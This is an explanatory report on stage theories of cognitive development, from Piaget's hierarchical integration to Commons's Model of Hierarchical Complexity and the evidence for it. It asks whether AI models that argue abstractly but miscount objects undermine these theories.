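# Hierarchical integration in stage theories, and AI systems that reason abstractly but fail basic tasks

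## What does it mean for one stage of thinking to be built on another?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can write an orderly argument about an abstract question but miscount the objects in a picture. Children learn to count objects years before they can argue in that way. The best-known theories of how thinking develops treat this order as necessary. They hold that abstract reasoning organises simpler abilities the child already has, so nobody should have the later ability without the earlier ones.

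A language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. Chatbots answer questions by producing such continuations. A multimodal model also handles other material, usually images, which it converts into numbers and processes alongside the numbers that stand for words. Psychologists developed the stage theories with children in mind, so whether an AI model that reasons abstractly but fails basic tasks is a problem for those theories depends first on what the psychologists claimed about children.

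### Piaget's periods

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) was a Swiss psychologist who studied children's answers to simple problems to explain how knowledge grows. Most textbooks list four periods in his account. *Le développement cognitif selon Jean Piaget*, a university course handout by Sarrazy, is the source for the ages given here. In the sensorimotor period, from birth to about two, infants know the world through actions such as sucking, grasping and pulling. In the preoperational period, up to seven or eight, children use words, drawings and make-believe to stand for absent things. The concrete operational period lasts until eleven or twelve. In the formal operational period that follows, they can reason about hypotheses as well as things.

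*Piaget's Theory* (Piaget, 1976) describes an operation as an action that a person can carry out and undo in their mind. For example, addition can be undone by subtraction. Preoperational children can picture an action but cannot yet reliably reverse it mentally.

Winstanley (2022) notes in *Stages in Theory and Experiment* that Piaget moved between three stages and four, sometimes within one work, and occasionally listed five or six. Piaget cared even less about the ages at which children reached each stage. He insisted, in a remark that Sarrazy quotes, that the essential thing was the necessary succession, in which a child must have passed through one step to arrive at another.

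### What a stage has to satisfy

In an interview that Sarrazy reprints, Piaget explained what a child early in the second year of life must understand to pull a blanket in order to get an out-of-reach toy lying on it. The child must already have worked out that one thing can rest on another, and that a thing can move from one place to another and remain the same thing. Only then can the child combine the two relations and use the blanket as a go-between. When the toy lies beside the blanket, the child leaves the blanket alone, which shows that the child is not just tugging at whatever is near.

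Piaget used the term "integration" for the way one stage builds on another. Hierarchical integration is the claim that a higher stage keeps the abilities of the lower stages and reorganises them into something new. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, quotes an example from late childhood by Bärbel Inhelder, Piaget's long-time collaborator, who described proportions as "operations applied to operations".

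Piaget thought that the abilities of one stage form a single system, not just a collection of combinations. He called this system a *structure d'ensemble*, or structure of the whole. He wrote out the system for infants using AB to mean a movement from place A to place B. A toddler who has the system can join two movements into one (AB + BC = AC), undo a movement (AB + BA = 0) and reach the same spot by another route (AC + CD = AB + BD). The toddler uses these abilities to walk back, go round a chair and find a lost toy. Piaget described an eleven-month-old boy who did not have the system yet. The boy had once fetched a ball from under an armchair. When the ball later rolled under a sofa and he could not find it there, he went back across the room and looked under the armchair. Mounoud (2000), in *Le développement cognitif selon Piaget*, says that babies acquire the system at around eighteen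 months, when they can find a toy under one of three cups on a tray even after someone has turned the tray.

In 1969 Adrien Pinard and Monique Laurendeau, two psychologists in Montreal, set out five criteria that a sequence must meet before its steps count as stages in Piaget's sense:

- Hierarchization: the steps come in the same order for every child, however early or late each one arrives.
- Integration: each stage takes up the abilities of the stage before and makes them part of something new.
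- Consolidation: each stage completes what the previous one prepared, and prepares the next.
- Structuring: the abilities of a stage form a connected whole. This is the structure of the whole under another name.
- Equilibration: each stage is a balance between the child's methods and the problems the child meets, and each balance is more stable than the last.

Brainerd examined the same five, with different names for two of them, and thought equilibration gave the most useful prediction. If development moves from one balance to the next, new abilities should appear in spurts with quiet periods between. The data he reviewed showed smooth, gradual change instead. Some abilities that Piaget assigned to the concrete operational period appear in preschoolers, such as putting sticks in order of length. Conservation, the knowledge that an amount stays the same when its shape or arrangement changes,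 develops piecemeal over the school years, early for number and very late for area. Class inclusion (seeing that a bunch of roses and tulips has more flowers than roses) seems not to appear until the age of formal operations. This spread also counts against structuring, because abilities that form a connected whole should not emerge piecemeal over eight years.

Piaget called this sort of unevenness horizontal décalage (from the French for a lag or offset), meaning that one person performs unevenly on tasks that the theory puts at the same stage. His example was sugar dissolving in water. Before seven or eight, children think the sugar is gone. Then they come to believe that it survives as invisible, weightless grains. At nine or ten they think the grains have weight. At eleven or twelve they finally predict that the water will stay at the same height after the sugar has dissolved, because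 the grains still take up room. All three judgements require the same reasoning, so according to the theory they should appear at the same age.

Winstanley calls the lag an anomaly for the stage theory. Piaget replied in 1968 that objects resist the child's reasoning to different degrees. Winstanley finds this unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain how they resist. Pinard and Laurendeau were less troubled by such lags, which by Brainerd's account they took to follow from consolidation. But if a gap of four years fits inside one stage, a teacher who knows a child's stage can predict rather little about how the child will do on any particular task.

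Horizontal décalage is a lag between tasks of equal rank, so it does not explain why an AI system might argue abstractly but fail to count a few objects, which is a much lower-ranked task. A thinker like that would contradict both the fixed order of stages and their integration, a much more serious problem for Piaget than a lag within a stage.

Brainerd made a further objection to structures, using one of Piaget's own problems. A snail sits on a board, and both the snail and the board can move towards or away from a line on the table. That gives four possible changes: reverse the snail, reverse the board, reverse both, or leave everything alone. These changes form what mathematicians call a group, in which making any two changes in succession has the same effect as making one of the four. Adolescents solve the snail problem and younger children do not, so Piaget took the group to be a structure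 of formal thought. But a table with two rows and two columns has the same structure (change the row, the column, both or neither), and primary school children handle such tables. Brainerd argued that the structure belongs to the tasks and not to one stage of the child. He concluded that "she solves it because she is at the formal stage" explains nothing unless someone can measure the stage separately from the solving.

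### Orange juice and water

Integration is easier to judge when one can see which earlier step a later one uses, as in a test by Gérald Noelting of Laval University in Quebec. Noelting (1977), in *Le constructivisme piagétien et la théorie de l'équilibration*, gave 23 problems about mixtures of orange juice and water to 321 pupils aged 6 to 16. For each problem, the pupils had to decide which of two mixtures would taste more strongly of orange, or whether they would taste the same, and write down why. Below, (3,1) means three glasses of juice and one of water. The ages, in years and months, are those by which half the children succeed at each level.

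| Level | Typical problem | What the child does | Earlier step it reuses | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA | (4,1) or (1,4) | Compares the juice | Telling more from fewer | 3;6 |
| IB | (1,2) or (1,5) | Finds the juice equal, then compares the water | The comparison from IA, with its effect reversed | 6;4 |
| IC | (3,4) or (2,1) | Compares juice with water inside each mixture | Comparing amounts, now within a mixture | 7;0 |
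| IIA | (1,1) or (2,2) | Sees that equal parts taste the same in any quantity | The relation from IC, held constant while amounts grow | 8;1 |
| IIB | (2,3) or (4,6) | Multiplies both parts of an unequal mixture | The scaling from IIA | 10;5 |
| IIIA | (3,1) or (5,2) | Scales one mixture until one ingredient matches, then compares the other | The scaling from IIB and the comparison from IB | 12;2 |
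| IIIB | (3,5) or (5,8) | Turns both mixtures into fractions or percentages | Scaling, then comparing the juice as in IA | 15;10 |

The first and last ages are somewhat uncertain. Noelting puts the first, 3;6, in brackets, and his sample had nobody under six. He gives the age for the last level as 15;10 in one place and 17;0 in another.

Sixteen-year-old Danielle's explanation of her answer to (1,3) or (2,5) shows the reuse clearly. One glass of juice goes with three of water, so two glasses of juice should go with six. There are only five, so the second mixture is stronger. The first step is scaling, from level IIB. The second step, comparing the water when the juice is equal, is what children do at level IB. The same thing happens at the top level with larger numbers. The mixtures (3,5) and (5,8) are 3/8 and 5/13 juice. Over a common denominator they become 39/104 and 40/104, and the last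 step is to see that 40 is more than 39.

Noelting used children's mistakes to illustrate equilibration, in which children first ignore the troublesome part of a problem, then deal with it separately, then coordinate it with the familiar part, and finally build a method that includes both. Louis, aged four, ignored the water and thought that (1,1) and (1,0) would taste the same because each side had one glass of orange juice. An eleven-year-old comparing (1,2) with (2,4) paired off juice and water one to one, found one glass of water left over on the left and two on the right, and chose the left. The child was using the level IIA method on a problem it does not fit.

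To test whether the levels came in order, Noelting checked whether pupils who solved a given problem had also solved all the easier ones. Of the 321 pupils, 319 succeeded on the easiest problems and 51 on the hardest, and a pupil's position on the scale was enough to reproduce 94% of the individual answers. He called the scale perfect, which is too generous because the difficulty of the problems alone would have reproduced 78%, but it is still a good scale. However, he compared pupils from different school years rather than following the same children as they grew up.

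In his article, Brainerd raised an objection that applies to any result like this. If a later task consists of an earlier task plus something extra, nobody can pass a sound test of the later task and fail a sound test of the earlier one, so the fixed order follows from how the psychologist defined the tasks. He called this a measurement sequence. His example was multiplication, which he defined as repeated addition. Children are bound to add before they multiply, so researchers learn nothing about a stage by observing that order. If a child appeared to multiply but not add, Brainerd would have concluded that either the addition test had failed a child who could add or the multiplication test had passed a child who could not multiply.

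The second of these happens easily. A child who has memorized the times tables can give the right product without adding anything, and if a test scores only the answer, the child will get credit for more than recall. In the juice problems, the objection is strongest at the upper levels, where the method includes a comparison from level IB by construction. It is weaker at the lower levels, because nothing in arithmetic forces children to attend to the juice before the water.

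### Five ways to follow on from something

One ability can reliably come before another without being part of it. In 1972 John Flavell, an American psychologist who had written a standard introduction to Piaget, distinguished five ways that an earlier and a later ability can be related. The juice test illustrates several of them.

Addition means that the later ability joins the earlier one and both stay in use, as when a child who counts on her fingers learns some sums by heart and keeps both methods. In substitution, the later ability replaces the earlier one. Children who judged a drink by its juice alone drop that rule once they take the water into account. Modification improves the earlier ability, as when scaling equal mixtures (level IIA) extends to scaling mixtures of any ratio (level IIB). In inclusion, the earlier ability becomes part of a larger one, as the water comparison does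 in Danielle's answer. In mediation, the earlier ability helps the child reach the later one but does not become part of it. For example, a child may count a row of buttons before and after someone spreads them out, find the same number every time, and eventually be able to say without counting that the number hasn't changed.

Inclusion is the clear case of hierarchical integration, because the old ability survives and is used in the new one. Modification is a borderline case, because something survives in altered form but whether anything has been reorganised depends on the example. The other three do not qualify, because addition keeps the old ability but organises nothing, substitution discards it, and mediation leaves it out of the finished skill. Abilities can appear in the same order under all five, so the order alone cannot show integration. Different parts of one level can also relate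 to the next level in different ways. The four-year-old's rule that more juice means a stronger taste does not survive, but the skill of comparing two amounts is still used at fifteen.

### Three claims inside "built on"

Saying that a higher ability is built on a lower one can mean any of three things. The names below are this report's own, not standard terms in psychology.

Component dependence means that the lower ability is a step inside the higher task, so nobody can do the task without it. For example, a traveller who wants to know whether she will make her connection has to read the times on the timetable. The Model of Hierarchical Complexity, a later stage theory that grades tasks, is based on this kind of dependence. The dependence is strict but narrow, because the task requires only the result of the step. If a friend reads the times aloud, the traveller only has to do the subtraction.

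Acquisition dependence means that a person must learn the lower ability first, whether or not it is useful afterwards. For example, many people learned to read by sounding out letters and now recognize most words at a glance. The fact that they began with letters doesn't prove they had to, since they might have been able to learn another way. Flavell's mediation is a weaker relation of this type, in which the earlier ability helps but may not be necessary.

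The boldest claim is cross-domain dependence, on which a higher ability in one area requires lower abilities in other areas. For example, someone relies on this claim if they expect a pupil who can't find his way around town to be unable to follow a legal argument. Following the argument doesn't take a sense of direction, so the expectation makes sense only if both abilities come from one underlying system. The structure of the whole was supposed to be such a system, but it has the least support of all Piaget's requirements for a stage. According to Winstanley, Piaget himself came to believe that ways of thinking often start in separate fields and develop at different speeds before they combine. Winstanley also describes a comparison that Pierre Dasen published in 1975. Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children from hunting and gathering communities acquired spatial concepts sooner than Ebrié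 children from farming communities in Ivory Coast. The Ebrié children were ahead on conservation, though not on every measure. This pattern would be hard to explain if one ability had to develop before the other could, although each might still require some minimum of the other.

These claims have very different implications for an AI model that argues well but miscounts. Arguing about whether promises bind doesn't require counting objects in a picture, so component dependence gives no reason to expect the argument to fail. Acquisition dependence concerns how children learn, and a program trained on text written by adults may not learn the same way. Only cross-domain dependence would rule out such a model. Component dependence does matter when the model is given a photograph of Noelting's glasses, because counting is part of that problem. A model that sees four glasses where there are five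 will compare the wrong ratios, but it doesn't have to count if the numbers are typed in.

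## How does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity define a higher stage?

Brainerd objected that Piaget had found a structure in certain tasks and then attributed it to the child. Since the 1980s, Michael Commons, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues have worked on a stage theory that treats the structure as a property of the task. In their Model of Hierarchical Complexity, a researcher works out how the steps of a task fit together before anyone attempts it, and assigns the task a whole number called its order of hierarchical complexity. People then try the task and either succeed or fail.

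The model assigns orders to tasks and stages to performances. A problem of order 10 has that order even if nobody has ever solved it, and someone who solves it has performed at stage 10. In *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, Commons (2007) criticises earlier theorists for scoring people's responses while ignoring what the task required. He makes no claims about structures in the mind. In *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, Commons, Li and colleagues (2014) define an action as any behaviour that produces an outcome, and a task as a set of actions needed to reach an objective.

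### What puts one action above another

An action is one order above certain other actions if it meets three conditions:

- Its definition refers to actions at the next lower order.
- It organises two or more of those actions.
- It organises them in a non-arbitrary way, which means that the task dictates how they combine.

*A Quantitative Behavior-Analytic Theory of Development* (Commons and Miller, 1998) gives a slightly stronger version of the last condition. The organisation must also be new, and it must be one that the lower actions cannot achieve alone.

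Under these conditions, a task is not of a higher order just because it is longer. Commons and Miller compare 1 + 3 with 5 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 7 + 18 + 56. More people will get the second sum wrong, but it repeats the same action, so its order is the same. They call this kind of difficulty horizontal complexity and measure it in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions a task involves. Finding out how one tossed penny landed takes one question, and finding out how two landed takes two.

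### The five axioms

Commons and colleagues give five axioms for assigning orders. In the table, h(a) is the order of action a, a ≻ b means a is more hierarchically complex than b, and a ∘ b means doing a and then b.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well ordered | If a ≻ b, then h(a) > h(b) | The more complex action gets the higher number |
| 2. Transitivity | If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c | An action above b is also above everything below b |
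| 3. Chain rule | h(a ∘ b) = max(h(a), h(b)), if h(a ∘ b) = h(b ∘ a) | If the sequence doesn't matter, the whole has the order of its most complex part |
| 4. Coordination rule | h(a ∘ b) = max(h(a), h(b)) + 1, if h(a) = h(b) and h(a ∘ b) ≠ h(b ∘ a) | If two actions of equal order must go in a particular sequence, the whole is one order higher |
| 5. Equal spacing (optional) | order (n + 1) − order n = 1, for every n | Each step up adds the same amount of difficulty |

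The definition depends mainly on the chain rule and the coordination rule, whose printed conditions contain an error. As printed, the coordination rule applies only if a ∘ b and b ∘ a have different orders. But if it applies to one, it also applies to the other and gives both the same order, so it can never apply. A later definition in the same article fixes this by comparing outcomes instead of orders. Actions form a chain if every possible sequence of them has the same outcome, and a coordination if at least one sequence gives the required outcome and at least one does not.

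The coordination rule also requires the two actions to be of equal order. Suppose a shopper reads a price off a label and then works out a 15% discount. She has to read the price first, but reading a number is much simpler than working out a percentage, so the combined task is of no higher order than the percentage calculation alone. A low-order step can therefore be necessary to a task without affecting the task's order, as with counting the glasses in a photograph of Noelting's juice problem.

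Each higher-order action contains at least two actions of the order below, so the minimum number of actions doubles with each step down. An action of order 8 contains at least two actions of order 7, four of order 6, and 128 of order 1, counting repeats.

### Working through a × (b + c)

In the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, containing an earlier task is not enough to make a task a higher stage. Commons and colleagues put both simple addition and simple multiplication at order 7. Multiplication, which Brainerd also used as an example of a task that contains an earlier one, meets the first condition because one can define it by addition (3 × 4 is 4 + 4 + 4). But a child can add the three fours in any sequence and still get 12, so the chain rule applies and the order remains max(7, 7) = 7.

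Now take 3 × (4 + 1), which combines the two actions:

- Add first, then multiply: 4 + 1 = 5, and 3 × 5 = 15.
- Multiply first, then add: 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 1 = 13.

Only the first sequence gives the right answer. The two actions are both of order 7 and their sequence matters, so the coordination rule gives 7 + 1 = 8. Another correct method is to multiply each number in the brackets separately: (3 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 12 + 3 = 15. This method also has a fixed sequence, because both multiplications must come before the addition. Commons and Miller call it distribution and point out that long multiplication depends on it. A pupil who works out 3 × 41 on paper multiplies the 40 and the 1 separately and then adds the results.

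However, a child who can only add could also get 15 by writing 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 1. These additions can be done in any sequence, so the child has done nothing above order 7. Commons concedes that simple addition gives the same answer, and says only that people who can do both show greater freedom of mental functioning. Under the scoring manual by Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005), *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*, a person gets credit for the higher stage only if they solved the problem by coordinating the lower actions. A marker can't tell whether they did so from the answer "15" alone.

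This makes task and performance harder to separate than they should be under the model. Commons and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they assign orders to laboratory tasks from another group's study. In one task, a letter appears briefly on a screen and the participant indicates which of two letters it was. They give this task order 3 for a pigeon, which only matches shapes, and order 6 for a human, to whom letters mean something. If the pigeon and the human are instead said to be doing different tasks, the researcher has to know how the participant is doing the task before giving it an order, even though the order was supposed to come from the task alone.

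### The list of orders

The 2007 introduction lists orders 0 to 14. The table gives an example of each order and the period in Piaget's theory that Commons matches to it.

| Order | Name | Example | Piaget's period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculatory | A computer runs a program exactly as written | Sensorimotor |
| 1 | Sensory and motor | Moving a limb in response to something | Sensorimotor |
| 2 | Circular sensory-motor | Reaching, grasping, babbling | Sensorimotor |
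| 3 | Sensory-motor | Responding correctly to a class of things | Sensorimotor |
| 4 | Nominal | Using single words as names or commands | Preoperational |
| 5 | Sentential | Stringing words together | Preoperational |
| 6 | Preoperational | Counting objects, telling a story | Concrete operational |
| 7 | Primary | Adding or multiplying two numbers | Concrete operational |
| 8 | Concrete | Long division, taking another person's view into account | Concrete operational |
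| 9 | Abstract | Using variables, or claims about "all" and "some" | Formal operational |
| 10 | Formal | Solving for one unknown, arguing from evidence | Formal operational |
| 11 | Systematic | Handling several variables together | Formal operational |
| 12 | Metasystematic | Comparing whole systems | None |
| 13 | Paradigmatic | Combining such comparisons into a new paradigm | None |
| 14 | Cross-paradigmatic | Combining paradigms into a new field | None |

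The names of the orders can be misleading, because the one called preoperational falls in Piaget's concrete operational period. Commons and colleagues also list order 15 (meta-crossparadigmatic), from past research. They say they are very confident that no order below 15 is missing, because they have tested the scheme on more than 50 sequences of tasks.

The Model of Hierarchical Complexity places counting objects at order 6 and arguing from logic or evidence at order 10. An AI system that argues well but miscounts therefore succeeds at a task four orders above one it fails.

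### From the order of a task to a person's stage

Commons defines stage with a short formula. For a participant S and a set of tasks A,

stage(S, A) = max{h(a) : a is in A and S completes a}.

A person's stage is therefore the highest order at which they complete a task in the set. In the 2007 version, completing a task "at least once" is enough. Suppose three people each try one task at each of five orders.

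| Order of task | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 8 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 9 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 10 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 11 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Stage** | **10** | **10** | **9** |

Ben solves only the order 10 task, but he has the same stage as Ana and is a stage above Cleo, who solves three tasks. The formula takes a maximum, so failures on lower tasks don't affect the result.

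The words "at least once" also leave the formula open to lucky guesses. If a test has five order 11 questions with two possible answers each, someone who tosses a coin for every answer has a 97% chance of getting at least one right, which would put them at stage 11. Researchers who use the model usually avoid this by scoring all of a person's answers together.

Ben's results fit badly with Commons's claim, in the same introduction, that people must complete and practise less complex tasks before they can acquire more complex ones. According to Commons and Miller, this order holds even if a teacher or an experimenter rewards people for learning in a different order. If they are right, nobody should really have Ben's pattern of abilities, and his results must come from a testing error of the kind Brainerd described. The next section discusses whether this fixed order is a discovery about people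 or just follows from how Commons defines the tasks. Either way, a researcher who reports only that Ben is at stage 10 leaves out the results that might have counted against the claim.

Commons also says that a person's stage differs from one area of tasks to another. He considers this unevenness, called horizontal décalage, normal, whereas Piaget treated it as an anomaly. The model keeps Piaget's structure of the whole only as a relation among ideal tasks, and nobody has to perform evenly across them. Mascolo (2008), in *The Concept of Domain in Developmental Analyses of Hierarchical Complexity*, goes further and says that people operate at a range of levels, rather than at a stage, depending on the skill, the task, the context and how much help they have.

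Help can change the order at which a person performs, even on a single kind of problem. Commons and Miller distinguish five levels of support. A pupil who has just started to learn distribution may need a worked example in front of her to solve 6 × (2 + 4), and so to perform at order 8.

The practice claim and the unevenness claim are compatible as long as they apply to different sets of tasks. Ben's failures are a problem for the theory if all five of his tasks belong to one sequence, in which each task uses the one before, but not if the tasks he failed were musical and the one he passed was algebraic. So the model does not require tasks in one domain to depend on tasks in another.

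Even within a single sequence, some lower abilities stop being needed. Commons and colleagues describe minor skills, which they call subsubtask actions, that a person needs only while learning something. The learned ability depends on these skills for its acquisition but does not include them as components, so under the theory a person could forget one and still keep what they built with it.

### Do tasks of a higher order turn out to be harder?

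Most of the evidence for the model uses Rasch scaling, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale, using only the record of who got which questions right. If a person's ability is b and a question's difficulty is d, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(d − b)). This chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty.

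The calculation does not use the orders the researchers assigned, so it could rank the questions quite differently, as happens with other theories. *Theoretical Complexity vs. Rasch Item Difficulty in Reading Tests* reports a rank correlation of only 0.23 between the difficulty theories of reading predicted for test questions and the difficulty Rasch scaling found.

Commons and Miller report a much closer match. They gave adults and fifth and sixth graders two multiple-choice tests, one about a balance beam and one about washing laundry, with questions mainly at orders 8 to 11. Order correlated with Rasch difficulty at .924 for the balance beam and .918 for the laundry. In the 2007 introduction, Commons gives r = .92 for a study he presented with two colleagues in 1997. A correlation of .92 means that order accounts for about 85% of the variation in difficulty.

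But these correlations compare questions rather than people. They show that higher-order questions are harder for the group on average, which would still be true if the group included a few people like Ben. Commons and Miller also mention a study that comes closer to the evidence a stage theory needs. It used an extension of Rasch scaling to look for jumps between orders, and people who performed at the lower orders rarely or never succeeded at the higher ones, while the reverse was not true.

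### The laundry study

The 2014 study used a longer version of the laundry test. The test descends from a problem by Inhelder and Piaget, in which a child has to change one thing at a time to find out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. Later researchers replaced the pendulum with healthy and sick plants, and Commons and his colleagues then replaced the plants with laundry. Earlier versions gave everyone the same problem and scored their explanations, which left the researchers unsure what stage some people were at. The 2014 version has separate questions for each order. In every question, people see what happened to some stained cloths and predict whether another cloth will come out clean.

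| Order | What the participant sees | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Two cases with one ingredient each | Find the same ingredient and repeat its result |
| 8 | Four cases with several ingredients | Find the same combination and repeat its result |
| 9 | Three cases with two ingredients | Work out which ingredient matters |
| 10 | Six cases with four ingredients | Find the one ingredient that predicts the result, whatever the others are |
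| 11 | Combinations of four ingredients | Find two that matter together, joined by "and" or "or" |

The order 9 questions contain fewer cases and fewer ingredients than the order 8 questions, but participants found them harder. This is good evidence that order measures something besides the amount of information.

The order 10 questions are less clearly a full order above those at order 9. Commons and colleagues say that the participant takes the order 9 action of testing one ingredient and applies it systematically to all four. But someone can test the bleach before or after the water temperature and reach the same conclusion, so another analyst might call this a chain and leave it at order 9. The order of a × (b + c) is clear from the rules, but classifying other tasks depends more on the analyst's judgement.

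The participants were 113 volunteers from online mailing lists, aged 18 to 70. About a hundred questions fell into five clusters on the Rasch scale, one for each order, with no overlap. On average, the easiest question at one order was 0.655 units harder than the hardest question at the order below. Neighbouring questions within an order were only 0.03 to 0.08 units apart. Order accounted for about 97% of the variation in difficulty.

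The gaps are real but not enormous. Someone with a 50% chance on the hardest question at one order would have about a 34% chance on a question 0.655 units harder. Another psychologist, Kallio, claimed there is no distinct systematic stage (order 11), and Dare Association's *Research and Papers* lists a 1995 reply by Commons and his colleagues. The published map of the laundry results does show a gap between orders 10 and 11, but it looks only about half as wide as the gaps above and below order 9.

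The test procedure may have widened the gaps. Everyone saw the questions from easiest to hardest, and the researchers marked missing answers as wrong. If some people gave up partway through, the later questions would look harder than they were. On the Rasch scale, the average participant is at about 0.5 and the hardest question is at 3.94, which gives that participant roughly a 3% chance of getting it right. But the question is only whether the cloth will be clean, so guessing at random should be right about half the time. Either people applied a wrong rule very consistently or many had stopped answering.

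Commons and colleagues also tested the optional fifth axiom, that the orders are equally spaced, and found no significant departure from a straight line in several tests. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the spacing is equal, so they also shifted the order numbers at random to see how large an error they could detect. Shifts of a quarter of an order made the predictions worse, but not significantly (p = .093). Shifts of 0.35 made them significantly worse (p = .006). The real spacing could therefore be uneven by a quarter of an order without showing up in these tests.

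### Is it the order or the amount of work?

A higher-order question might be harder just because it involves more calculation. Commons tested this in 2008 with four sets of problems, and the 2014 article reports the results. He first predicted performance from order alone, then added other features, such as the number of calculations and the size of the numbers. In the table, a weight of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

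| Problem set | Weight of order alone | Weight of calculations, when added | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance beam | .977 | .218 | 2.5% |
| Algebra | .961 | .117 | 1.3% |
| Infinity | .921 | Not significant | Negligible |
| Laundry | .964 | .168 | 1.0% |

Order predicts performance on these problems much better than the number of calculations does. But the researchers wrote the questions to differ in order, and if the amount of calculation varied much less, the regression was unlikely to detect its effect. A stricter test would compare order 8 questions that need many calculations with order 9 questions that need few.

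The way researchers write the questions also limits what the other results can show. They build a question of order 10 around a step of order 9, so Brainerd's objection to measurement sequences applies, and it isn't surprising that difficulty rises with order. The gaps in difficulty are more informative, because nothing guarantees that the questions will cluster. But these researchers aimed every question at one of five orders, and someone who didn't know the theory might well have written questions of in-between difficulty.

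The model has had little independent testing. Commons and colleagues cite two earlier studies, both co-authored by Commons, in which order accounted for over 90% of the variation in difficulty. He also co-authored a 2010 study of the balance beam, according to the Dare Association's list. Learning Discourses' *Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, a commentary from outside the group, notes that the model has not reached a broad audience in education and has attracted few relevant commentaries there. It also questions whether a theory based on formal mathematics can be as free of cultural bias as its supporters claim.

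## Can people have a higher ability without the lower one?

Ben, the imaginary test-taker who passed an order 10 task and failed the three below it, would be a problem for any stage theory if he were real. But if a theory defines its stages so that nobody like Ben could exist, the absence of such people is not evidence for the theory. Psychologists and philosophers argued about this in the 1970s. Their argument affects how much we can learn from children who never had the usual early experiences, or from patients who lost a basic skill but kept an advanced one.

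### Is the fixed order a discovery or a definition?

If children everywhere learn one thing before another, that tells us something about how they think only if they could have learned the two in the opposite order. Brainerd argued that in many of Piaget's sequences they could not. One of his examples is how children come to understand number. At first a child can't match two rows of counters one to one. Later the child can match them, but thinks the match is gone once someone spreads out one of the rows. Finally the child knows that the rows still match. No child could reach the last step without the middle one, because there has to be a match before anyone can know that it still holds.

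James Tanner, a British expert on children's growth, thought the fixed order of stages was a powerful argument that the stages exist and have a basis in the nervous system. Brainerd answered with an example from calculus. To differentiate 5x³, a student multiplies 5 by 3 and writes 15x². People always learn to multiply before they learn to differentiate, but nobody thinks that genes decide when they learn calculus. Teachers pass on both skills, and multiplication comes first because differentiation uses it.

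Brainerd did not claim that all of Piaget's sequences work like this. Piaget held that children everywhere grasp topological relations, such as inside and outside, before Euclidean ones, such as distance. A child could conceivably judge which of two sticks is longer before understanding what it means to be inside a fence, so this order would be a real finding if it held up. Sequences that follow from definitions are still useful, because if a child seems to break one, the researcher knows that something is wrong with a test.

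Three years before Brainerd's article, D. C. Phillips and Mavis Kelly raised a similar problem about hierarchical theories in education and psychology generally. These theories say that later stages incorporate earlier ones. Phillips and Kelly asked whether researchers had discovered this or whether it followed from how they had described the stages. If it follows from the descriptions, no experiment is needed to establish it and none can overturn it.

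In 1996, Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado defended Piaget against many criticisms, most of which they attributed to an interpretation of the theory that Piaget did not share. They stressed that he wanted to explain how children come to know that something must be true, as well as that it is true. A seven-year-old who says "it has to be the same, you only moved them" has grasped this kind of necessity. Any good account of how the child reached that understanding will include steps that presuppose one another, so on this view the logical links between steps are part of the subject rather than a flaw in the theory.

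This is a fair account of why Piaget's sequences look the way they do, but it doesn't make their order evidence for his theory. If the last step presupposes the one before, finding them in that order supports Piaget no more than it supports the rival theory that children learn each step by copying their parents.

A definition also doesn't show how a person does a task. A child who knows the times tables, for example, may multiply without using the step that the definition mentions. A teacher can check by asking for a product the child hasn't memorized, such as 7 × 13, and watching what the child does.

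The three kinds of dependence differ in how testable they are. Component dependence, in which the lower ability is a step inside the higher task, is true by definition once a researcher has defined the task, because anyone who gets the answer without that step counts as doing a different task. Researchers can still test whether people use that step to solve a given problem. One person who learned the higher ability without the lower one would refute acquisition dependence, in which people must learn the lower ability first. Cross-domain dependence, in which an ability in one area requires abilities in another, is the most testable because the required abilities aren't part of the first ability's definition, just as no definition of arguing includes shapes or distances.

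Integration implies that a higher ability still contains the lower one, so a person who loses the lower ability should lose the higher one too. The fixed order implies nothing about losses, so Brainerd seems to have been wrong to think that integration simply restated it and made no prediction of its own. Healthy children don't often lose abilities, so the best evidence on this point comes from patients.

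### How to tell an exception from a slip

In almost every study of a sequence, a few people pass a later task and fail an earlier one. When 321 pupils answered Noelting's 23 juice problems, a pupil's place on the scale failed to predict 6% of the answers, or about 440. In each case, the pupil missed a problem that should have been easy for them or solved one that should have been too hard. Rasch analysis of problems that represent Piaget's stages similarly finds a strong but imperfect order.

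Exceptions like these can appear even if no real ones exist. Suppose 200 children can all add and multiply, but each test wrongly fails 5% of them because of slips. If the slips are independent, about nine or ten children (200 × 0.05 × 0.95) will fail addition but pass multiplication, and probably none of them will fail a second addition test. A child who fails repeatedly is more likely to be a real exception. Noelting's figures come from one round of testing, so they can't be used to distinguish real exceptions from slips.

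Researchers have also looked for exceptions where they seemed most likely, by comparing children from different cultures and children who differ widely in measured intelligence. Children with intellectual disabilities have mostly gone through Piaget's steps in the usual order, but more slowly. This counts against the idea that the order depends on ordinary schooling or an ordinary pace of growth. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because many of the steps are impossible to take in reverse.

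### Has anyone skipped a moral stage?

Arithmetic doesn't guarantee the order of Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, so they are a better place to look for exceptions. Kohlberg, an American psychologist who extended Piaget's approach to morality, asked people about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that might save his wife's life. Kohlberg scored people's reasons and ignored their choices. At Stage 1 people worry about punishment, at Stage 3 about what those close to them expect, and at Stage 4 about what keeps a whole society working.

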